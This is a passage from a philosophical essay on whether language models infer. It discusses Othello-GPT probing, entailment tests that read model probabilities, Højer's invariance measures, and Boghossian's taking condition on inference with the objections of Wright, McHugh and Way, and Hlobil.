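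The premise has a different weakness, because the case Stoljar and Zhang use to defend it supports a weaker claim than their argument needs. They ask us to imagine someone who "in no case at all" responds correctly to the evidence, and they say we would do better to conclude that this individual isn't a thinker. Many people will find that plausible, since it is hard to say what would make such a creature's states beliefs about anything. But it shows at most that a thinker must get something right. A system that drew the correct conclusion one time in five would meet that requirement without being rational as they define it.

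The weaker claim is enough if all of ChatGPT's premises are about words and all of its conclusions are about the world, because then all of its inferences fail. A few exceptions would break the argument. So with this premise, too, the argument depends on whether a model can have premises about anything besides words.

### What training does not settle

We can't conclude that a language model lacks premises about the world just because we trained it to predict words. That would be the redescription fallacy, which Millière and Buckner warn against. The coin network shows why this is a mistake, since its task concerns single letters, but to do well it has to track how much evidence supports each prediction. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* describes a language model as a Markov process, whose next step depends only on its present state. That description doesn't settle the question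 either, because it leaves open how the network computes the step.

But the charge of fallacy concerns what a system was trained *to do*, so it doesn't refute the premise about evidence, which concerns what the system was trained *on*. A student who cares only about pleasing the examiner may still learn a lot of history from her books, but someone who had only ever seen meaningless squiggles would learn none, whatever her aims. Stoljar and Zhang can therefore argue that a system trained only on text has only facts about text as evidence. Millière and Buckner accept that the training data and the training task plausibly limit what a model can learn to represent, but their point implies that the matter can't be settled without looking at trained models.

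Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's internal states can represent the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists contained only the names of squares, such as F5 and D6. Nobody gave the model the rules or told it there was a board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a separate small program that uses the network's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

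So the activations contain information about the board, roughly as smoke carries information about fire. To test whether the network also uses this information, researchers alter the activations and watch the moves change. Goldstein and Levinstein set four further conditions for representation. The states must affect behaviour, support reasoning of a familiar kind, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models satisfy all four. An earlier version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why we might expect this from training on text. Someone who has to predict the words of a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics.

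The Othello result may not extend to bananas, because the full board position can be computed from the list of moves, whereas texts about bananas leave out most of what is true of them and contain some things that are false. It is also unclear what the network's states represent. Since the board follows from the moves, any state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated fact about the list of moves, and a determined critic can say that the network represents only the list. Training doesn't obviously settle this. It favoured those states because they helped to predict the next move in the list, but they helped because they matched the board.

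I think the critic's reading becomes strained when one internal state explains a model's behaviour across many kinds of text. Suppose the same state becomes active for "The banana is still green", for the French translation of that sentence and for a story in which someone puts a banana back to wait a few days, and the model also uses it to answer questions about taste. Describing the state as "unripe banana" is much shorter than describing it as a response to a huge, irregular class of strings, and it lets us predict which new strings will activate the state. This is a reason to prefer the shorter description, though it doesn't prove that the description is right.

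Even then, we would have only a premise about bananas, not yet an inference. But the complaint about use and mention would no longer apply to every step the model takes. If the model has one state that stands for the banana's being green and another that links green bananas to unripe ones, a step to "This banana isn't ripe" goes from premises about bananas to a conclusion about bananas. How the model acquired those states is a separate question, since a person who has only read about bananas can still reason well about them.

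### Difference-making or association

Pietsch holds that language models already perform induction, a recognised kind of inference. He says they use variational induction, in which we find out what a phenomenon depends on by varying its circumstances and watching what happens. Francis Bacon and John Stuart Mill recommended the method, and experimenters rely on it when they change one factor and hold the rest fixed. For a language model, the phenomenon is the next token and the circumstances are the earlier tokens in their order. After "The banana in the bowl is green, so it is not yet", a likely next word is "ripe". Replacing "bowl" with "basket" changes little, but replacing "banana" with "carpet" makes "ripe" very unlikely. According to Pietsch, training picks out which differences matter, and the finished model amounts to a vast collection of probabilistic laws that connect combinations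 of tokens with what comes next.

Pietsch has a good case for calling this induction. The laws go beyond the training texts, and apart from assumptions about the network's design, such as the number of layers, nobody builds in hypotheses about language beforehand. The comparison with experiments is looser. An experimenter can change the banana and leave the bowl alone, but a network in training cannot choose its texts, and many things vary together in them. Pietsch answers that the training data must draw on as wide a range of contexts as possible. This helps separate relevant differences from accidental ones, but only where the texts contain the right contrasts.

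This induction is about language, as Pietsch himself says, so Stoljar and Zhang could accept his whole account and classify the induction as correct inference about tokens.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, by Luciano Floridi, Jessica Morley, Claudio Novelli and David Watson, argues by contrast that language models only appear to perform abduction. People who see smoke infer a real fire because they know that fires cause smoke. On this view, a model outputs "fire" after "smoke" because it has learned an association between the two words, which occur together in its training data as cause and effect.

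In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. In the imagined answer, the model mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then names the battery as the most likely cause "based on your description", although the user has described nothing beyond the cold. Floridi and colleagues explain the phrase as a conversational move that models learn from people, who often finish by naming the most likely cause.

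Pietsch's idea suggests a way to check this. Suppose the user adds that the engine turns over at its normal speed but won't fire. A weak battery is now a much worse explanation, and a fuel or ignition problem is a better one. If the model still gives the battery as the cause, its "based on your description" was indeed empty. If it switches to fuel or ignition, the description affected its answer in the right way. Floridi and colleagues wrote the car answer as an illustration, so it doesn't show which a real model would do.

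They could reply that a switch to the fuel is still just an association, between a longer description and a different answer. But if "association" means that "smoke" calls up "fire" wherever it occurs, a model should also suggest a fire when the smoke comes from a fog machine on a stage. If it means that the whole context affects what comes next, in whatever way proved useful in training, association is hard to distinguish from Pietsch's probabilistic laws. The two papers disagree less about what the network does than about what to call it, and they discuss different kinds of inference. A model could imitate other people's abductions about cars by making real inductions about text.

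Another reason Floridi and colleagues give for denying that models perform abduction is that a model proposes explanations without testing them against reality. In their statistical terms, it samples from its prior expectations and has no external feedback to correct them. This criticism is fair for a model that invents a diagnosis and receives no further information about the patient, but it doesn't describe what happens within a prompt. The coin network's expectation moved from a prior of 0.50 to 0.67 by the tenth toss. A detail about how the engine turns over can serve as evidence in the same way as a toss, if the model responds to it correctly.

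They also set the standard for abduction lower than their conclusion suggests. They say that a Bayesian network, a program that stores how probable various symptoms are given various diseases, in effect infers the best explanation when it computes the most probable diagnosis. Such a program doesn't understand illness, has no experience of patients and doesn't check its answer. If it can still infer the best explanation, a lack of understanding or experience can't rule language models out. The difference must be in what the computation is about. The designer of a Bayesian network decides that one variable stands for pneumonia and another for a cough. Nobody assigns meanings to a language model's internal states in this way, so we can only find out by experiment whether one of them stands for a flat battery.

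## Reading entailment from the probability of the next sentence

We can also look for signs of inference without examining the inside of the network, by using the probabilities that a model gives to whole sentences. People rarely state what they have just implied, so a model that predicts their texts well will often give a low probability to a sentence that follows from the text, even if the model has learned that it follows.

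### A letter about the rain

Suppose "If it rained, the streets are wet. It rained." appears in a letter to a friend. The writer will probably mention something new next rather than add that the streets are wet, because her friend can work that out. The table shows invented probabilities for the next sentence when a model continues the letter as it is, when we add "Therefore", and when we add the question "Are the streets wet?"

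| Next sentence | Nothing added | After "Therefore" | After the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The streets are wet", or just "Yes" | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| "We stayed in and played cards" | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| "The streets are dry", or just "No" | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| All other sentences together | 0.989 | 0.349 | 0.059 |

With nothing added, the card game is ten times as likely as the wet streets, but after "Therefore" the wet streets are twelve times as likely as the card game. The premises entail the same things in all three columns, so we can't tell from a sentence's probability alone whether it follows. Adding "Therefore" also makes the card game five times as likely, even though it doesn't follow from the premises, because people use the word for practical consequences as well as logical ones.

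### What speakers leave out

If people avoid stating what they have already implied, then what they leave unsaid is evidence of what they have implied. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses this to derive a test for entailment that needs only the probabilities of texts.

The simplest case is a speaker who picks at random among the sentences she knows to be true and can stop talking at any point. After saying x, she can stop in any situation where x is true, but she can say y only where y is also true. Averaged over these situations, she is therefore as likely to say y next as to stop if x entails y, and less likely if it doesn't.

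Real speakers don't talk at random. The second kind of speaker follows the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to say as much as is useful and no more. She chooses her next sentence with a probability proportional to

exp(α × I(y | x, w) − c(y)).

Here w is the state of the world as she knows it, and I(y | x, w) is the information that y gives a listener who has already heard x. The number α sets how strongly she prefers informative sentences, and c(y) is a penalty for saying y, such as its length. She never says anything false, because a false sentence has an information value of negative infinity. A redundant sentence has an information value of zero, so she gains nothing by saying it and still incurs the penalty.

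According to the theorem, x entails y exactly when

P(y | x) / P(end | x) = P(y | y) / P(end | y),

where "end" means that the text stops. The right-hand side concerns a speaker who has just said y. Repeating it would add nothing, so only its cost affects how likely she is to repeat it rather than stop. If x entails y, then saying y after x adds nothing either, and the two ratios are equal. Dividing by the probability of stopping cancels whatever else affects all continuations of x alike. The logarithm of the left-hand ratio minus that of the right-hand ratio gives a score, and a score of zero indicates entailment.

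As an example with invented numbers, suppose x is "I have two cats" and the text ends after x with probability 0.1. Suppose also that a speaker who has said any of the sentences below is a thousand times as likely to stop as to repeat it, so the right-hand ratio is always 0.001.

- "I have a cat" has a probability of 0.0001 after x. The left-hand ratio is 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the score is 0 and the test reports entailment.
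- "One is orange" has a probability of 0.02. The ratio is 0.2, which is 200 times too high, and the score is about 5.3.
- "I don't have a cat" has a probability of 0.000001, which allows for an occasional slip. The ratio is 0.00001, a hundred times too low, and the score is about −4.6.

Entailed sentences score zero, between contradictions, which score below zero, and sentences that add information, which score above it. Because the test averages over situations, a sentence that is false in most of the situations x allows, but very informative in the few others, can also score zero by coincidence. According to an erratum to the 2022 paper, a near contradiction can pass the test, so "exactly when" is too strong.

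The theorem makes two large assumptions. The speakers must never be redundant, which makes sense only if their listeners never miss anything, and the language model must have learned the probabilities of their texts perfectly. Even then, the result concerns the probabilities and not how a system computes them, so entailment could be read just as well from a giant table like the one in Block's conversation machine, if it listed the right numbers. An ideal model of these speakers also gives "I have a cat" a low probability after "I have two cats" because the first sentence already entails it. The model could therefore track entailment perfectly while hardly ever stating a conclusion.

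An alternative to using a model is to count how often sentences occur together. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that this would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For ten-word sentences it would take about 10¹⁷, because each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21.

A model that generalises can detect entailment better than raw frequencies can. They showed this with simulated speakers, who produced up to ten million texts in an artificial language of seven utterances about three possible situations. A simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two was better at separating entailed pairs from the rest. But they doubted that this would carry over to large language models, because the test depends on the probability of saying the same sentence twice. People seldom do that,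 so training barely penalises a model for getting that probability wrong.

### The test on ordinary English

The doubt was partly right. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on four collections of sentence pairs built by crowd workers, in which people had judged whether the first sentence entails the second. The smallest, RTE, has 2,490 pairs and the largest, MNLI, has 392,702. They also generated five smaller sets from templates, each for one kind of entailment. They took the probabilities from the smallest and largest models in six families, all from 2023 or earlier, ranging from a GPT-2 with 117 million weights to a Llama 2 with 70 billion.

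Merrill and colleagues evaluated the test with ROC-AUC, the percentage of cases in which it correctly ranks a random entailed pair against a random pair without entailment, so guessing gets 50. On all four large collections, the scores of the biggest Llama 2 model separated the pairs better than chance, though far from perfectly, and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. According to the first version of the paper, they made this baseline by ranking the pairs by the length of the first or second sentence, in ascending or descending order, and keeping the ranking that worked best.

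But entailed sentences scored higher than new information, the opposite of what was expected. The result was much the same when Merrill and colleagues left out all contradictions, so it doesn't arise just because contradictions are unlikely. Models that predicted ordinary web text better also did better on the reversed test. In another model, Pythia-12b, the effect rose sharply on three of the collections after about a billion tokens of training.

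Results on the template sets were mixed. The reversed test worked for passives, where "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen". It also worked for "all" and "some", and for sentences like "Liam baked Noah a cake", which entails "Liam baked a cake". The original test worked better for "and" and "or", and mostly for numbers. "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but hardly anyone would say the second after saying the first, so the theory about speakers seems right here.

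The results may not be due entirely to sensitivity to entailment, because entailed sentences may share more words with the sentence before them, and the length baseline doesn't rule that out. Some of the templates are also weak evidence. The alternative to "Liam baked a cake" is "Liam baked Noah", which is odd in any context, and the alternative to "Some of the crops failed" is "None of the crops failed", which contradicts the premise. The passives are better evidence. "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" are equally ordinary and each repeats one name from the premise, so a model has to distinguish who saw whom to give the entailed one a higher probability.

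### Why people repeat themselves

Merrill and colleagues suspected that real writers are more redundant than the theory allows. They took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, and used two trained classifiers to find runs where the first five sentences entail the sixth. After they removed mistakes by hand, the share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a news collection.

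For comparison, they assumed that instead of each redundant sentence, a speaker could have said an equally long one carrying 10 units of information. She would then choose the redundant sentence at most 0.0045% of the time, or once in about 22,000 (exp(10)) times. The observed rates are roughly fifty to four hundred times as high.

About 44% of these sentences repeat an earlier statement, often for emphasis. In one review, a customer who has complained about a lemon in his beer adds that it was "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% are summaries or conclusions. A Wikipedia article on an extinct animal, for example, rules out the alternatives and ends, "So, it is very likely to be an edaphosaur." This conclusion relies on the background knowledge that the animal must belong to one of two groups.

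These rates are still low, which fits the letter about the rain, where the next sentence was very unlikely to be a consequence. The reversed test instead compares one particular entailed sentence with one that isn't entailed. Sentences that add new information have nearly all the probability between them, but there are countless such sentences. After the premises about rain, "The streets are wet" may be much less likely than the sentence about the card game and still far more likely than "My cousin has bought a boat."

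Merrill and colleagues considered two reasons for the reversal. One was that speakers might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If so, repeating the first sentence several times in the prompt should remove that motive and restore the original direction. With five repetitions, the test still worked backwards, and better than before. Adding blank spaces instead of repetitions also improved it, which suggests that the extra tokens helped by giving the models more computation.

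Their preferred explanation is that an argument makes its conclusion easier to process. A listener who would struggle with the bare claim about the extinct animal can follow it easily after the reasons, so a speaker has grounds to give the reasons first and then state the conclusion, even though it is redundant by then. Let Δ(x, y) be the amount by which x reduces the cost of y. The test score then becomes

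E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y),

where E(x, y) is what the original theory predicts. If Δ(x, y) is large enough when x entails y, entailed sentences score higher than others.

If this account is right, irrelevant sentences between the premise and the conclusion should lower the score, because they make the explanation less helpful. Adding distractors such as "James lives in Tokyo" between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France" lowered the score in all the largest models, but results for the smaller ones were inconsistent. The paper calls this weak evidence. The account also doesn't predict which constructions will follow the original test, and the models may just estimate some of the probabilities badly.

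This surprising result is consistent with the earlier theory. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved that some test for entailment exists for any speakers whose choice of words depends sufficiently on meaning, but their proof doesn't specify the test, which could even differ between a news report and a logic textbook. So the 2024 results show that the models' probabilities vary with entailment, but they don't give us a reliable way to tell from those probabilities whether one sentence entails the other in a given pair.

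Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) found in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs* that words had higher surprisal (minus the logarithm of their probability) in sentences that contradicted the premise. This held across several datasets and openly available models. Both the original and the reversed test predict that contradictions are unlikely, so the finding doesn't help us choose between them. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) includes test items for redundancy. When someone asks for a favourite fruit, "Watermelon which is juicy" is meant to be a better answer than "Watermelon which is a fruit", because "watermelon" already entails "fruit".

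### Højer's kernel

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Bertram Højer starts from the same kind of statistical regularity but draws a sceptical conclusion. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel κ, a rule that assigns each context x a probability distribution κ(· | x) over the next token. The context can be at most L tokens long, and earlier tokens don't affect the prediction.

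This is less restrictive than it sounds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ full-length contexts, and each can have its own distribution. The network's weights define these distributions implicitly.

Højer takes reasoning to be logical, systematic thinking, and he argues that nothing in a model's architecture or training enforces logic. Training fits the kernel to a body of text. If writers usually state a valid conclusion after certain premises, the kernel will tend to produce one too, but it isn't guaranteed to do so every time. A chain of thought is the same kernel applied repeatedly, so in his view researchers who call it "reasoning" are describing the format of the output.

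Højer proposes that they say "inference" instead, because the word has a clear meaning in statistics and machine learning and lacks the psychological connotations of "reasoning". That might work among engineers, but for philosophers and psychologists "inference" has the same connotations. Højer himself wants models to achieve "logical and systematic inference", which is more than the statistical sense requires. The coin network infers in the statistical sense without applying any logical rule.

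The lack of a guarantee isn't decisive either, because people's judgements of validity also shift with how believable a conclusion is, and we don't usually conclude that people never reason. However, Højer offers two ways to measure how closely a model's behaviour approximates logic.

The first measure, transformation invariance, concerns changes to the context that preserve its logic. If t is such a change, the model's predictions before and after it should differ by no more than a small number ε:

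TV(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε.

TV stands for total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give each token. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. Suppose we swap the two premises about rain, and the probability of "So" falls from 0.40 to 0.30 while that of "The" rises by 0.10. The distance is then (0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10.

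Swapping premises is a fair test, but some other changes that preserve logic should change the next token. If we replace "streets" with "roads" throughout, a perfect reasoner that has just written "So the" should continue with "roads" instead of "streets". The two distributions might hardly overlap, and the measure would score this as a failure unless we translated the predictions back before comparing them.

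The second measure, inferential invariance, concerns a rule such as modus ponens. Whenever y follows from x by the rule, the model should give y a probability close to one:

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, for some small δ.

When y is a whole sentence, we have to read κ(y | x) as the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, since κ predicts one token at a time. In the letter, "The streets are wet" had a probability of 0.001, so δ would have to be at least 0.999. By this measure, the model almost completely fails at modus ponens, although it made no mistake in continuing the letter the way people write letters.

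Even a system that only drew conclusions would fail. Suppose the premises are "If it rained, the streets are wet. If it rained, the match is off. It rained." Both "The streets are wet" and "The match is off" follow by modus ponens, but only one of them can come next. Their probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or lower, and δ must be at least 0.5. With n such conclusions, δ must be at least 1 − 1/n. If we also allow the rule that leads from "It rained" to "It rained or pigs can fly", there are infinitely many conclusions, and no δ below 1 is large enough. Different wordings of the same conclusion divide the probability further.

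The measure makes sense only if the prompt asks about a particular conclusion. A model that reasons well can give "Yes" a probability close to one after "Are the streets wet? Answer yes or no", and also after "Is the match off?" But a model that answered "Yes" to every question would do equally well, because the measure covers only conclusions that follow from the premises. We therefore also need to ask about the streets after other premises, such as "If it rained, the streets are wet. It did not rain", and allow "can't tell" as an answer.

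## A gloomy train of thought: must a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion?

A habitually depressed man thinks, "I am having so much fun," and then, as always happens to him, immediately thinks, "Yet there is so much suffering in the world." The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, uses this example to show that one thought can cause another without any inference. The first thought causes the second because of its content, since a thought about his shoelaces wouldn't have had that effect. But he hasn't concluded from his having fun that there is suffering in the world.

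A person can infer a conclusion from a premise that doesn't support it. Suppose a superstitious man has the same two thoughts as the depressive, and is convinced that somebody always suffers for our pleasures. He infers the suffering from the fun, though he infers it badly, because fun is no evidence of suffering. The support is no better in his case than in the depressive's, so something else must explain why he is inferring and the depressive is not.

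### Frege's "because"

Boghossian's answer comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, for whom inferring is making a judgement "because we are cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it". Boghossian changes this in two ways. People also infer from falsehoods, so he requires only that they regard their premises as true. And nobody can be cognisant of a justification that doesn't exist, so Frege's wording would rule out bad inferences. Boghossian therefore replaces "cognisant" with "takes". Under his taking condition, a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that.

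The superstitious man satisfies both parts, and the depressive satisfies neither. If the depressive came to believe that fun is evidence of suffering but went on thinking of suffering out of habit, he still wouldn't satisfy the second part.

We can't replace taking with a requirement that one thought directly cause the next. The depressive's thoughts meet that requirement, since nothing comes between them, but he doesn't infer one from the other. The requirement does rule out some other cases that aren't inference. In one that Boghossian borrows from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, someone sees Aline, believes that he sees her, drops his coffee in surprise and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other.

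The condition would explain why we hold people responsible for how they reason but not for what a thought happens to remind them of, since reasoning would be something a person does to find out what her beliefs support. It also allows deduction and induction to be different kinds of inference, and not just different standards for judging one. A scientist may not mind being told that her inference isn't deductively valid, but a mathematician ought to worry, because she took her premises to guarantee her conclusion.

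Boghossian gives an example of an inference that seems impossible. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone claims to infer this directly from the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic, without knowing any proof. The axioms and the theorem are true, but Boghossian thinks an ordinary person couldn't make this inference even if she were willing to be irrational, because she can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem.

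### The Tortoise and the wet streets

The trouble starts when we ask what sort of state a taking is. The obvious candidate is a belief that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a short dialogue in 1895 that shows what can go wrong with this. A Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument and challenges Achilles to make him accept the conclusion. With rain in place of Carroll's own example, the Tortoise begins by accepting two statements:

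1. It rained.
2. If it rained, the streets are wet.

He doesn't yet see why he should accept that the streets are wet. Achilles tells him that anyone who accepts 1 and 2 has to accept it, and the Tortoise agrees to write that down as well:

3. If 1 and 2 are true, the streets are wet.

The Tortoise now has three premises and still no conclusion. If drawing one requires him to believe that his premises support it, he needs a belief about all three:

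4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the streets are wet.

The list can grow forever, and every line on it is true. But the Tortoise never concludes that the streets are wet, because accepting another premise is different from drawing a conclusion.

Perhaps line 3 is a belief that stays in the background while the reasoner moves from 1 and 2 to the conclusion, rather than an item on the list. Boghossian objects that we then have to say how a background belief differs from a premise. Presumably the conclusion rests on the premises and not on the background belief, but an account of inference should explain what it is for a conclusion to rest on something. The reasoner would also need some justification for line 3, and it is hard to see how she could get one without using the rule that the belief is supposed to license.

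The belief that the premises support the conclusion may also be too sophisticated to require of every reasoner. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks his friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and runs to look behind the hedge. The boy seems to reason, though he may have no concept of a premise or of one statement supporting another.

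In 2012 Boghossian preferred to say that we take premises to support a conclusion by following a rule. For example, someone whose policy is to answer every email at once treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it. Rules are also general, as inference is. Boghossian doesn't need to know much physics to be confident that if a Malament–Hogarth space-time has no Cauchy surface, and x is such a space-time, then x has no Cauchy surface. He thinks he is confident of this because he accepts modus ponens as a general rule.

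But following a rule seems to require inference. The owner of the inbox has to think that her rule is to answer every email at once, that this is an email, and that she should therefore answer it. If every inference requires following a rule and following any rule requires an inference, nobody can make a first inference. We could avoid this by saying that following a rule is just being disposed to conform to it. Boghossian replies that this leaves out how the rule guides the person following it. He says he is disposed to conclude that the streets are wet *because* he follows modus ponens, and since a disposition can't explain itself, following the rule must be more than having the disposition.

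He ends by treating rule-following as a basic notion that we can't analyse, and he accepts that this makes it hard to see what natural process an inference could be. This is a serious drawback, because an unanalysable notion gives us nothing to look for when we want to know whether a network follows modus ponens or merely produces the same outputs.

### Doing without taking

In his *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, Crispin Wright (2013) first objects that Boghossian defines inference as a way of forming judgements. People also infer from suppositions, as a mathematician does when she assumes the opposite of her theorem. Wright therefore replaces "judge" with "accept", and counts supposing something as accepting it within a limited context. Boghossian (2019) adopts similar wording in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*. With this change, a language model could infer from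 "It rained" without believing that it rained, provided that it can accept things in some weaker sense.

Wright's serious objection is a dilemma about the content of a taking. The content could be general, so that the reasoner approves every step from p and "if p then q" to q. The reasoner then has to recognise that the step about the rain has this form and is therefore approved, which is another inference. Or the content could be specific, so that the reasoner approves only the step about the rain. But people can take endlessly many steps of the same form, so they can't have a separate approval ready for each. They have to derive the specific approval from something general, which also requires an inference.

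So Wright argues that at some point a thinker must move from one mental state to another without first approving the move. He then sees no reason to deny that an inference can be such a move. On his account, the Simple Proposal, a thinker infers q from p when she accepts p and moves to accepting q for the reason that she accepts p. He compares this with ordinary action. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the kitchen. Her desire and belief explain why she goes, and she doesn't also need to think that they give her a good reason to go.

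This separates the depressive from the superstitious man, since having fun isn't the depressive's *reason* for thinking about suffering. However, Wright doesn't say what makes something a thinker's reason, which is what we wanted to know about these two men. He also admits that bad inferences are a difficulty for his view. In his view, a thinker can have beliefs only if she largely conforms to rules such as modus ponens, and this is how the rules can govern her thought without her consulting them. But some people regularly infer from "If it rained, the streets are wet" and "It didn't rain" that the streets are not wet. Nobody needs to do that to have beliefs, so Wright can't explain in the same way why it counts as an inference.

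McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, ask how it could be rational to take one's premises to support one's conclusion. Suppose a detective concludes from the fingerprints on a weapon that the butler did it. If taking is believing, she must believe that the fingerprints support this conclusion. She can't observe the support as she can the fingerprints, so she has presumably inferred it from a general principle about fingerprints and weapons. That inference would need its own taking, which would also have to be rational.

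McHugh and Way also distinguish taking from treating. To treat p as supporting q is to handle p in a way that would be appropriate only if p supported q. One can do this without representing any relation of support. They find it plausible that reasoners treat their premises as support, but this is much less than the taking condition requires. A program that applies modus ponens to typed sentences arguably treats its premises as support, though nobody would think it has an opinion about them.

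### Trusting a worthless horoscope

If someone can infer a conclusion without taking the premises to support it, we have to explain why remarks of the form "p, so q, but p does not support q" are absurd. Suppose a student says, "My horoscope promised me great things, so I will pass the test, but my horoscope doesn't support that conclusion." She hasn't contradicted herself in the usual way, because she could be right about the horoscope, the test and the lack of support.

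Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, uses this absurdity as a test. He thinks an account of inference should explain why it is impossible, or at least seriously irrational, to draw a conclusion while judging that the inference to it isn't good. He complains that philosophers can mean almost anything by "taking", whereas hardly anyone will deny that such remarks are absurd. He suspects that the taking condition appeals to us because, when we try to imagine a person who infers without taking, we end up imagining someone who could sincerely talk like the student.

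Hlobil is puzzled by how an inference can clash with a judgement. One judgement can contradict another because both have contents, but an inference is something that a person does. Boghossian answers that the inference results from a taking, which has a content that the student goes on to deny. Hlobil thinks Boghossian couldn't have given this answer in 2012, when he identified taking with following a rule and declined to analyse rule-following further. That leaves unexplained why it is irrational to follow a rule that one believes to be wrong. Wright has a similar problem, since he doesn't explain why it is irrational to act for a reason that one believes to be bad.

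McHugh and Way think we can explain the absurdity without assuming that a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion. The student relies on something she judges to be worthless, and going so badly wrong by her own standards is enough to make her irrational. They compare her with a person who believes something while believing there is no reason to believe it. He is irrational too, but not because every belief comes with a second belief that there is a reason for it. If it did, the second belief would need a third, and so on without end.

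This comparison considerably weakens the argument for taking. But Hlobil later strengthened the test in *Inferring by Attaching Force* (2019), pointing out that it is also irrational to draw a conclusion while suspending judgement about whether the premises support it. The student would sound hardly any better if she said, "so I will pass, but for all I know, the horoscope doesn't support that." If so, a reasoner must be committed to her inference being good, not merely lack a negative opinion of it.

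Hlobil uses the test to reject the idea that a taking is an intuition, an impression that the conclusion follows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A person who knows about the illusion can rationally believe that the lines are equal even though they still look unequal to her. Similarly, she could rationally judge that her premises don't support a conclusion even though she has the impression that they do. An impression therefore doesn't commit her firmly enough to count as a taking.

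Another proposal makes the taking part of the belief in the conclusion. According to Hlobil, the philosopher Ram Neta holds that to infer that the streets are wet is to make a single judgement, "It rained, and therefore the streets are wet." Roughly, this includes the judgement that one's belief about the rain justifies one's belief about the streets, so there is no separate step at which the Tortoise could interrupt. But on this view a child would need the idea of one belief justifying another to infer anything. Hlobil also raises a new objection to any view on which taking is a kind of belief. We can acquire a belief just by accepting someone's word, but he argues that nobody can acquire a taking that way.

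The Fermat example shows what he means. Suppose a mathematician you trust tells you that the Peano axioms support the theorem. You now have the missing belief, and you can reason that the axioms are true, that an expert says they support the theorem, and that the theorem is therefore true. But this inference uses the expert's word as a premise. You still can't infer the theorem directly from the axioms.

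In his own account, Hlobil compares inferring with judging. A person can think of the streets as wet without judging that they are, for instance while wondering about it. Judging adds what he calls doxastic force to the thought. Inferring, he suggests, adds inferential force to the premises and conclusion as a structured group of thoughts. Since a force isn't a further thought, the Tortoise can't add it to his list. But we need some way of telling when it is present, because the depressive and the superstitious man have the same thoughts in the same order, and only the superstitious man attaches inferential force to them.

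### From 2.0 down to the frog

People have applied the word "inference" to many things besides careful argument. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, arranges them in grades, from the most reflective to the least:

- In 2.0, a thinker asks herself what follows from something she believes, sees that a certain conclusion follows, knows the principle behind the step, and draws the conclusion for that reason.
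- In 1.75, she does the same without knowing the principle.
- In 1.5, an adult remembers that it rained and goes straight to the conclusion that the streets are wet. She could ask what follows, but she doesn't.
- In 1.25, a child makes an equally quick inference and may not even be able to ask the question.

Animals, the human visual system and machines come below the four human grades. Boghossian holds that only the human grades are inference in the sense that matters to the theory of knowledge. In that sense, a reasoner bases her conclusion on the premises, that basis can be good or bad, and we can hold her responsible for how well she reasons.

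Quick inferences are difficult for Boghossian, because nobody notices taking the premises to support the conclusion when making them. He says that the taking is tacit. Someone with a new phone, for example, follows the instructions for unlocking it step by step. After a few weeks she unlocks it with her mind on other things, but the rule still guides her, and she tries to recall it if the phone won't open. Postulating states that nobody notices looks like a convenient way to save a theory, but Boghossian replies that we need tacit guidance anyway to explain how people play the piano or use a language.

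Boghossian excludes animals mainly because he doubts that they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith contrasts a frog with a piping plover. The frog keeps swallowing metal pellets rolled past it as if they were flies, and never learns. A nesting plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but it stops doing so for a particular visitor once it has learned that the visitor is harmless. Kornblith counts this as reasoning, because the bird's stored and new information interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts also interact on the basis of their content.

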